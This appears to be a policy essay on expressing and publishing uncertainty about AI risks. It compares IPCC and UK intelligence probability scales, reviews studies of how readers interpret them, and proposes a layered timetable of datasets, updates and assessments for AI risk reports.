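Keeping a radiologist at every hospital saves nothing, so the regional team is the better choice when p, the probability of Augmented Growth, is above 16%. AI alone is better than the regional team only when p is above 68%. An adviser who puts p at 20% and another who puts it at 65% disagree strongly about the future of AI, but both should recommend the regional team.

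This also makes it easier to elicit expert judgments. A panel would struggle to agree on a probability for each scenario, but it could probably say whether reliable, secure AI by 2030 was more than 68% likely. If nearly all members said no, the ministry could rule out the option of using AI alone.

Some decisions have no middle option like the regional team. If a government has only one chance to buy a £5 billion data centre, and the purchase pays off only in the faster scenarios, the objection is right that the probability of those scenarios matters a great deal. The minister can try to create a middle option, such as paying for the right to buy later, but if the seller refuses, she will need someone's estimate of the odds, even a rough one.

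Dropping the extremes would make a set of scenarios look more informative, but it wouldn't add any information. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They recommend that agencies include fast AI progress among the contingencies they prepare for. A minister can reasonably spend little on a future she thinks unlikely, but she should at least know which of her policies would fail in it.

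## Expressing uncertainty in words, numbers and charts

Most readers see experts' probabilities and planners' scenarios as a sentence or a chart. "Likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 95% to another. Some institutions therefore use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each word stands for a published range of probabilities.

### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC's three working groups used to express certainty in different ways. The physical science group mostly used likelihood, while the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence (IPCC, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, 2010). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three groups a common system, and the IPCC kept the system's terms for the sixth assessment. The table shows the likelihood scale beside the one British intelligence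 analysts use.

| IPCC term | Probability | British intelligence term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
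| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | Just above 0% to 5% |

The probability ranges for the IPCC's likelihood terms overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues treat the boundaries of these ranges as fuzzy, and tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is.

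Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors judge it without a formula, from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and from how far experts agree. The next table shows what they may report for each combination of evidence and agreement.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
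| Medium agreement | No rule given | No rule given | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| Low agreement | Only a description of evidence and agreement | No rule given | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

When authors can't assign a confidence level or likelihood, they describe the evidence and agreement, for example as "medium evidence, high agreement". Three of the nine combinations have no rule, including "medium evidence, medium agreement", which presumably fits many real findings.

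The choice also depends on how much the authors know about the quantity. If they can't measure it or don't understand what drives it, they describe only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction or rough size of a change, they can add a confidence level. For example, they might be confident that AI will increase attacks on hospitals without being able to say by how much. If they have a range, they attach a likelihood to it where they can. They give a likelihood for an event, or a full probability distribution, only when their confidence is high or very high.

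In that last case they don't have to state the confidence level. An informed reader can therefore infer from "very likely" alone that the evidence is also good, but most readers won't have studied the guidance.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes complaints that IPCC authors applied the uncertainty language inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that its scales are hard to tell apart. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, add that IPCC authors often set confidence levels by judgement rather than by a process others could repeat. This is partly self-criticism, because Mastrandrea, a co-author, helped write the guidance. Miersch and colleagues recommend basing confidence on systematic reviews where these exist.

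### The intelligence yardstick

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

British Defence Intelligence developed a shared scale in the early 2000s to prevent this. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current version, which analysts across the UK government now use. There are gaps between the scale's ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

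The two scales use similar words for different probabilities. A British analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". A minister who reads both kinds of report can easily confuse the scales.

Neither scale suits very small probabilities. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for 4%, for the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 study of AI risk, and for one in a million, although the differences between them matter greatly when the event is a catastrophe.

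British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They consider the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They then explain the remaining doubt in a short statement and, where appropriate, say how to reduce it. The IPCC's grid does not include volatility, but assessing it would be useful in AI reports because a well-supported finding about AI can be out of date within months.

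### What readers take the words to mean

In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table defining its probability terms, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

People read the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table defining them. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the outcome won't happen, when the IPCC meant 10% at most. Printing the numbers in the same sentence as the words helped.

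In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a much larger version of the experiment, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was the same, and interpretations varied less between languages when the text included the numbers. This is strong evidence that a table at the front of a report isn't enough. However, the experiments measured whether members of the public understood the intended meaning, not whether anyone made better decisions.

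In a later experiment with 1,202 participants, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2021) found that numbers worked better than words alone, and that adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit. The main reason to keep the words is that people will use words anyway when they repeat a finding, so a report's writers may as well choose which ones.

People also combine forecasts differently when they are given in words rather than numbers. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig (2022) found that when two advisers both say 60%, people tend to settle on about 60%, but when both say "likely", people move towards "very likely". This is a problem for reporting AI risks, because a minister may read similar warnings in two international reports that share a chair and much of their evidence, and become more confident than that evidence justifies.

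Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so "unlikely" may not mean the same thing for a software fault as for a pandemic. They also recommend giving the probability of both outcomes, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, because people react differently to each.

Fewer studies have tested policymakers. Valentina Bosetti and colleagues (2017) asked negotiators and other policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference to estimate warming by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' results, and asked again. The policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They revised their estimates more when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. Business students who did the same exercise revised their estimates more than the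 policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them, so results from students may not apply to policymakers.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact, such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of uncertainty. The statement was either a numerical range or a note that the true figure could be higher or lower.

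People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range is therefore less likely to reduce trust than a vague verbal admission of uncertainty. These were facts about the present, though, and a minister might react differently to a wide range for AI risk in 2040.

Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2022) found a larger drawback in a related series of studies. They gave about 6,500 people public health information, some of it labelled with the quality of the evidence. A label of low or uncertain quality made people trust the information less and use it less in their decisions, while a high-quality label made no significant difference compared with no label. Authors who write "low confidence" should therefore expect some readers to ignore the finding. That is often the right response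 to weak evidence, but it is dangerous when the finding is that a catastrophe is possible, because readers may take low confidence to mean low risk.

### Fan charts

A fan chart shows a forecast as a set of shaded bands that widen with time. The Bank of England has published them for inflation since 1996. In the modern version, the darkest band should contain the outcome 30% of the time and the whole fan 90%. The Bank's policymakers set the width using past forecast errors and their own judgement, and can tilt the fan if they think the risks are greater on one side.

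In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended in a review for the Bank of England that it stop publishing its fan charts. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, attracted little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios instead, showing what would happen to inflation and interest rates if, for example, energy prices rose.

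Bernanke was right that a fan chart doesn't show what would push inflation to the edge of the forecast range, which is what someone setting interest rates most needs to know. Scenarios can show this, but not how often forecasts go wrong. A reader could use both, and a plain table of past errors would provide most of the information in the fan chart.

A fan chart for AI would have a weaker basis than the Bank of England's, because there is no long record of forecast errors from which to set its width. METR's interval for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete in February 2026 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end and doubling every seven months gives 57 hours in February 2028. Starting from the high end and doubling every four months gives about 4,200 hours, or more than two working years. On an ordinary axis, the top of the fan would leave the lower values too compressed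 to read, while a logarithmic axis, where each gridline is ten times the last, would make this 74-fold range look modest.

A fan chart also suggests that the middle of the range is the most likely outcome, which is as misleading as an average when experts fall into two camps. Plotting each expert's estimate as a dot would be better. Bosetti's result gives some reason to think that policymakers would also pay more attention to the dots.

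### Unlikely but very damaging

A range that contains most outcomes can leave out the most important ones. Under very high emissions, the IPCC gives a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100. "Likely" here means there is up to a one-third chance that the true figure lies outside the range. Someone siting a nuclear power station on the coast also needs to plan for a rise above that range.

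The IPCC adds that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out", because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up. It assigns this projection low confidence and draws it as a dashed line above the shaded range. This is a good solution because readers can see the size of the danger, the date and the emissions that would lead to it, while the dashes show that the line has less support than the rest of the chart.

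The IPCC has called such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, a label that has caused trouble because it covers two different situations. In one, scientists have estimated the probability and it is low. For example, the IPCC considers it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C, and in one illustration it labels anything outside that range low-likelihood. If the remaining 10% probability is split evenly between the two sides of the range, there is a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming. Few engineers would accept a 5% chance of a bridge failing. In the other situation, as with the ice sheets, nobody knows the probability.

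Climate scientists discussed the term "low likelihood" at a workshop in Paris in November 2025, recorded in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). They agreed that it wrongly implies that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it to be low. They proposed "high impact potential" (HIP) for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe over large areas, and advised authors to write "HIP event" rather than "HIPE". The proposal is not IPCC policy, but the next assessment will have a chapter on such events.

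The workshop also recommended storylines for cases of deep uncertainty. A storyline is a consistent account of how an event could unfold and what would follow, with no probability attached. One might begin with heat and drought striking several major farming regions in the same year, then trace the effects through harvests and prices to a global food shortage. Storylines can also include numbers. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC averaged five models with warming near the top of the very likely range, did the same for five even hotter models, and mapped what each average would mean around the world.

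A storyline makes a neglected danger easier to plan for. But vivid stories tend to seem more probable than they are, and a storyline includes no probability to correct that impression. Writers should state alongside it that they haven't estimated how likely it is.

### A yearly chance and a 50-year chance

A constant risk of 0.1% a year amounts to a 4.9% risk over 50 years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Both figures describe the same risk, but a reader might dismiss the first and worry about the second. In 1978 Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people were more favourable to seat belts after hearing the chance of injury over a lifetime of driving than after hearing the chance on a single trip. Because the choice of period can influence readers even when the evidence is the same, a report on long-term risk should give both the annual and cumulative figures.

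For AI, where the yearly chance will probably change, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance in the first year, p₂ is the chance in the second year if nothing has happened yet, and so on. The first-year chance is 0.1% in every row of the table.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth each year | 0.65% | 1.0% |
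| Stays the same | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Rises by a tenth each year | 1.6% | 70% |

The yearly risk could fall if safeguards improve faster than AI systems, or rise if they don't. It could also be concentrated in a few years when systems are very capable and defences are still new. These assumptions make little difference to the total risk over ten years, but over 50 years they matter more than the starting figure.

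A subtler problem is that nobody knows the yearly chance, even if it is constant. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI poses no risk of a certain disaster and a 10% chance that the risk is 1% a year. The chance in the first year is 0.1%, as before. But over 50 years it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or 3.9%, rather than the 4.9% that a known yearly chance of 0.1% would give, because each safe year is some evidence that the risk doesn't exist.

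The period a probability covers can also determine whether a risk is assessed at all. An AI disaster that was impossible for two years and then had a 1% chance every year would fail the two-year test in Britain's national risk assessment, although it would have a 38% chance of happening within 50 years. A guide to the assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives the test's threshold of 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.

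### The wording of the two AI reports

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of "plausible" paths for AI progress up to 2030, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. The range covers almost everything that could happen, so no event before 2030 could show the claim to be wrong. They add that there is little consensus on which path is most likely, which is useful to know but doesn't tell a minister whether the chance of acceleration is 2% or 40%.

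They describe loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is close to the definition that the climate scientists proposed in Paris, and it is better than calling the risk unlikely without evidence. A storyline could begin from the three conditions they name for loss of control: capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and opportunity. They don't give an amount of harm by a stated date, as "2 metres by 2100" does. They report that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible and others find them likely enough to deserve attention, but they don't indicate how many hold each view.

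The same report shows that a number can be much more useful than a word like "plausible", because readers can check whether it was too high or too low. In a study the report cites, experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and the same chance of scoring 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported a top score of 88% on a version of the test that includes harder problems. One early result doesn't refute a 50% forecast, but it suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress.

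The UN Panel's account of where AI is heading is vaguer. It has three stages:

- In the short term, larger models, widespread use of reasoning models and early agents doing real tasks.
- In the medium term, systems that understand cause and effect, networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for seeing inside models, and established rules for governing AI.
- In the long term, agents that organise and improve themselves, and exponential acceleration of the technology.

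None of the stages has a date or a probability. A government might reasonably take "long term" to mean 2028 or 2060, and would prepare very differently for each. The list also mixes predictions with hopes. It places established rules for governing AI in the medium term, which a reader could take as a reason to relax, but those rules will exist only if governments write them.

Elsewhere the Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The UK government's guidance for intelligence analysts discourages this kind of sentence, giving "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of wording that implies a judgement without making one.

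The Panel uses numbers for the economy, but one is hard to interpret. The main text puts AI's contribution to US productivity at about 1.2% a year by 2030, citing a survey of experts. A footnote gives the same 1.2% as the economists' forecast for productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution could be much smaller.

Disagreement among the Panel's 40 members is also hard to see. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points members objected to, or how many objected to each.

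### Rewriting one sentence

The claim that AI progress could plausibly accelerate is the easiest to improve, because figures already exist in METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues cite a few pages later.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Event | In some two-year period, effective compute grows as much as it did from 2018 to 2024 |
| Period | Before 2029 |
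| Likelihood | 20% according to AI forecasting experts, 8% according to superforecasters (medians) |
| Confidence | Low: there were only 18 forecasters, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude |
| Dissent | The groups nearly agree if AI first outperforms people on month-long research projects, so they seem to differ mainly on whether it will |

This is longer than the original, but separating the parts lets a sceptical minister see that the figures are weak without concluding that the risk is small. It also lets someone updating the report see what to change. For example, METR's finding in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed should affect the likelihood but not the definition of the event.

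An IPCC author might not be allowed to state a probability for a long-term risk from AI. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues permit only a description of the evidence and agreement. That rule suits a field where better evidence usually arrives before the next report, but for AI it would remove nearly every long-term probability. A reasonable compromise is to report such figures as the estimates of a named group, as the table does, and to keep the report authors' own likelihood statements for better-supported findings.

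Reporting dissent also requires a way to identify it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argued that AI had no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy and that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should create one. Bommasani, who also helped write the 2026 AI Safety Report, cited the IPCC's practice of describing alternative interpretations when its authors can't agree. The UN Panel, set up since, could identify and report dissent fairly easily by having its 40 members vote privately on each main finding and printing the result beside it.

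### False precision and words that cannot be wrong

British intelligence analysts use words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The same objection applies to AI. The half point in METR's median of 20.5% means little, because the median came from eight experts. Numbers can also hide confusion, as the Panel's 1.2% does.

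Rounding avoids most false precision. "Roughly 10% to 30%" is no more precise than "unlikely", and readers are less likely to misunderstand it. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range or a full distribution to their own verbal scale when there is enough information to give one.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) also found that forecasts consistently became less accurate when rounded to the probability ranges behind common verbal scales, including one recommended for intelligence analysts. They tested this on 888,328 forecasts about world politics. The result is evidence against the idea that numerical probabilities for unique political events are meaningless. But most of the questions were short-range, so it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk over 50 years.

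In an earlier study, published in 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals probabilities in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information. Critics of false precision tend to fear the opposite. But the critics were partly right about the people making the estimates. When the professionals had to give probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the less accurate professionals.

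More seriously, vague wording protects the writer. In two experiments, Michael Thaler, Mattie Toma and Victor Yaneng Wang (2024) gave some people an incentive to inform their readers and others an incentive to persuade them. In one experiment, academics described research findings to policymakers. People with an incentive to persuade were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers, and they slanted the words more than the numbers. People who write AI reports may not want to mislead anyone, but readers can't tell that from a word like "plausible".

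When someone has estimated the probability of a risk, it is better to print a rounded number beside a word such as "unlikely", and to state who made the estimate and what period it covers. When nobody has, it is more honest to write "limited evidence, low agreement" than "uncertain" or an invented 5%. A storyline describing how the risk could unfold can still show ministers what they would be dealing with.

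## Choosing the publication format and timetable

Even a carefully worded finding is of little use to a minister if it reaches her a year late or is deep in a long document she never opens. Publishers of risk reports mostly choose among six formats.

| Format | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Weighs a whole literature and shows the reasoning | Takes about a year or longer, and few officials read all of it |
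| Summary approved line by line | Governments find it hard to disown | One government can block a sentence |
| Risk register with a matrix | Fits dozens of risks on a page and names someone responsible for each | Hides huge differences between risks in the same square |
| Short update | Replaces the figures that have changed | Gets less review, and may treat a month's news as a trend |
| Thematic brief | Explains one event or subject while people are still deciding what to do about it | Favours whatever is in the news |
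| Continuously updated dataset | Stays current, and outsiders can reuse it | A change of method can look like a change in the world |

### How governments approve a climate summary

The IPCC combines the first two formats. Scientists write long chapters, and governments approve a short summary of them.

Approval starts years before the final meeting. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects from the nominees, as Bommasani describes. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments then send written comments on the draft summary. Finally, delegates and authors meet for a week or two to go through the summary sentence by sentence. Any delegation can object. The authors then offer another wording or explain why the evidence rules out the requested change, and harder disputes go to a smaller group. A sentence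 passes once nobody objects. Governments accept the underlying chapters as a whole rather than line by line.

Because the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, a delegation will find it much easier to get a true sentence deleted than a false one added.

Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of recent IPCC summaries with the approved versions. Government review and approval usually made the text longer, by 17% to 53%. In the one summary they followed from start to finish, most of the changes came when the authors answered written comments before the final meeting, and these changes mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. At the meeting, delegates pushed more for examples and policy relevance. These findings are more favourable to government review than the usual anecdotes, but three of the four researchers had worked for the IPCC.

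They also found that summaries shrank where the politics were most sensitive. The best-known case is the 2014 meeting in Berlin on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject because they would only approve sentences that made no government uncomfortable. The delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the full report, but a minister who read only the summary would not have seen it.

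In return, the IPCC gets governments' agreement to every sentence, which makes it hard for them to dispute the science later. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the cuts. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report. The Council on Foreign Relations says approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The meeting that approved the sixth assessment's final summary, in March 2023, overran by two days, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before the end.

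The UN Panel on AI does not need governments to approve its text. At its launch in July, according to the UN's automatic transcript, Bengio mentioned the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. But the Panel's 40 scientists still have to agree on wording that the most cautious of them will accept, which can also weaken the text. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told reporters that the findings were the minimum everyone accepted, and that the most contested ones had needed the most negotiation.

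In reports on AI, line-by-line approval by governments would be worth the delay only for text that stays valid for years. Governments could approve a glossary, a list of metrics and a definition of a serious incident every few years, and leave the findings to the scientists. Having approved the terms in advance, they would find it harder to dispute what a figure means once it starts to look bad.

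### Two very different risks in one square

A risk matrix plots likelihood against impact, usually with a few levels of each. The UK's public National Risk Register has five of each, with likelihood levels of below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Suppose a ministry uses these likelihood levels and sets its highest impact level at 1,000 deaths or more. The risks and other numbers in this example are invented.

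| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood level | Impact level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI triage in hospitals | 6% | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Engineered pandemic | 24% | 1,000,000 | 4 | 5 | 240,000 |
| Long failure of the power grid | 4% | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 40,000 |

Faulty triage and the pandemic are in the same square, although the pandemic's expected death toll is 2,000 times higher. Many organisations also multiply the two levels to get a score. Triage then scores 20 and the grid failure 15, so the ministry would deal with triage first, even though the grid failure has over 300 times as many expected deaths.

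Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these faults are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more likely hazards tend to be less severe, as is common in national registers, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

The highest impact level causes the most trouble for AI risks because it has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 2,000 people can fall in the same square as human extinction. A matrix also has no square for a risk whose likelihood nobody knows, so officials have to guess the likelihood or leave the risk out.

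The register is still useful because naming an official beside each risk makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is dealing with it. A ministry could keep the register but print the estimated ranges instead of the scores, divide the top impact level into steps of ten, and put risks of unknown likelihood in a separate column.

### A year, six weeks and two months

The International AI Safety Report is a full assessment. An interim version came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, according to the UK government's page for the report (2025). Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published it a year later, in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts, and then country nominees, senior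 researchers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft.

AI changed too much in 2025 for readers to wait for the next full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its *First key update* (2025), on capabilities, appeared on 15 October, and its *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards, on 25 November. When Bengio and colleagues explained the change to more frequent publication, they noted that the length of software task the best systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. The updates were a good idea, but their timing was awkward, because readers got nothing for eight and a half months, then two updates and a new edition in under four. The updates may not have saved much consultation either, since the *Second key update* also credits technical feedback to a panel with representatives from 30 countries.

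The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, partly to complement the UN Panel. Dividing the work lets each group review fewer subjects more carefully, but it depends on the Panel covering the subjects that Bengio and colleagues dropped. So far the Panel has covered them only briefly, in a report of under 50 pages on seven domains.

The UN Panel worked much faster. Its members did not know one another when the General Assembly appointed them in February, and they wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half. The Panel published it on 1 July with figures up to May, and few international bodies publish figures that recent. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

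The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report shows signs of haste, though. A chart of test scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". These slips are harmless, but the report also gives two conflicting accounts of its 1.2% productivity figure, which is a more serious error. Another week of checking might have caught all three. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the civil society project CADE expects it to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May.

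The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took about two months to produce its first thematic brief. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, and the Panel published on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Panel separated what the breach had shown from what more capable agents might do, and did not predict a severe loss of control. This is the right way to write quickly about an alarming event. The Panel also labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", warning readers that the text might change. That warning matters because, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, the Panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

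National bodies can publish evidence that nobody else has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws mainly on the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. In late 2023 the best systems almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 the best systems completed them over 40% of the time. The institute tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast or a literature review, a useful warning that more publishers should include. The institute has good reasons to withhold the details of its most dangerous tests, but this means outsiders have to take those results on trust.

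### When the dataset changes and AI does not

A continuously updated dataset seems to reduce delay but not eliminate it. METR keeps one on its web page and warns that it may measure a new system late or skip it for lack of staff.

Changes in method are a bigger problem. In January 2026 METR introduced a new set of tasks that included more long ones. METR reported that the length of task AI could complete had doubled every 165 days since 2023 when measured on the old set, and every 131 days on the new one. The change raised the implied growth over the same period from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR published the old and new estimates side by side, so a careful reader could see that the new tasks had changed the estimate, but a reader who had saved only the headline figure would probably have thought that AI progress had recently sped up.

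In September, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, confusingly published three versions of its index in about seven days, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, adding new tests and dropping one that had become too easy.

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Fable's score fell 13 points and it lost its lead because the company had changed the test. Each revision was sensible, since a test that every leading model passes can't be used to rank them. But a figure that a minister quoted from the index could have been wrong within days. A dataset that officials rely on needs version numbers, a log of changes, and a frozen copy every few months that people can cite.

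### How fast a figure ages

If a quantity doubles every d months, a figure printed t months ago is now too low by a factor of 2^(t/d). The table applies this formula to task length, using the UN Panel's range of four to seven months for the doubling time.

| Age of the figure | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times too low | 1.2 times too low |
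| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Seven years | 4,096 times | About 2.1 million times |

An IPCC assessment cycle lasts roughly seven years. The world warms by 0.2°C to 0.3°C a decade, so a climate report's temperature figure goes out of date by up to about 0.2°C over a cycle. If an AI report on the same cycle had printed a task length of 12 hours, by the end of the cycle that length would have grown to about 25 years of full-time human work at the slower rate, and to more than 12,000 years at the faster rate. Nobody could time a person on such a task. The calculation is a poor forecast of AI in seven years' time, but it is a good reason not to print the figure in a report published every seven years.

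Progress will be hard to follow on this measure even over the next year or two, because METR's current tests become unreliable above about 16 hours. Ballerano (2026) stresses in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that this is a limit of the tests, not of the machines.

The same formula gives a sensible interval between updates. If readers can tolerate a figure that is too low by a factor of 1.5, it stays usable for d × log₂(1.5) months, or about 0.58d. That is four months at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one, so published task lengths need updating about every quarter. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, quarterly updates may be too infrequent.

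Much of what a risk report contains doesn't depend on task length. A system that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as likely to attack a hospital or eight times as useful to a hospital. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Other findings change only when institutions do. For example, the Panel's observation that developers largely design their own safety tests will stay true until a law or a contract changes that practice.

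Some conclusions seem stable and then suddenly stop being true. Suppose a report says that AI agents can't yet carry out a break-in that would take a skilled person 40 hours, when they can manage 12-hour tasks. Reaching 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings, which is seven months at the faster rate and twelve at the slower one. A yearly report could therefore be wrong on this point well before the next edition. A single event can also invalidate a conclusion, as the Hugging Face breach did with February's reassuring judgement about loss of control.

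### Separating the slow from the fast

Some evidence about long-term AI risks goes out of date much faster than other evidence, so no single timetable suits all of it. A publisher could split its work into parts and update each one about as often as its contents change.

| Layer | Contents | Timing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Task lengths, test scores, incidents, computing power | As results arrive, with a frozen copy every quarter | Two members of staff check each entry and log changes |
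| Short update | What the new figures change in the last assessment | Every quarter, in four pages at most | A few outside specialists, within two weeks |
| Thematic brief | One major event or neglected subject | Within two months of an event | Specialists before release, then a corrected version three months later |
| Yearly assessment | Evidence on risks and safeguards | A fixed month | Full staged review |
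| Long-range volume | Paths to harm, scenarios to 2040 and beyond, effects on schools, jobs and institutions | Every three years | Full staged review, with governments approving the definitions |

The layers work only if the writers connect them. A long-range volume could say that a typical hospital would struggle to contain an agent able to carry out a 40-hour break-in. It could then refer readers to the dataset for the task length agents can currently manage, since that figure is unlikely to stay accurate for three years. When the figure passes 40 hours, the editors will know which passage to revisit.

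The writers should also mark the conclusions that don't depend on fast-changing figures. Otherwise, readers who notice an out-of-date test score in chapter one may dismiss a chapter on pensions that is still sound.

The quarterly update should come out even if nothing important has changed, in which case one sentence will do. If a publisher issues updates only when it has something alarming to report, readers will learn to treat every update as an alarm.

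### Staff, reviewers and tired readers

Publishing in several layers costs money. METR's November capability update (Kinniment and colleagues) lists eleven contributors. If eleven people each spent three weeks on every quarterly update, four updates would take 132 weeks of work a year, or about three full-time jobs. The dataset might need another two people, and the briefs two or three more. For comparison, the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 14 people in its secretariat, in addition to the writers. A government could easily pay for a team of this size, but a small research group could not.

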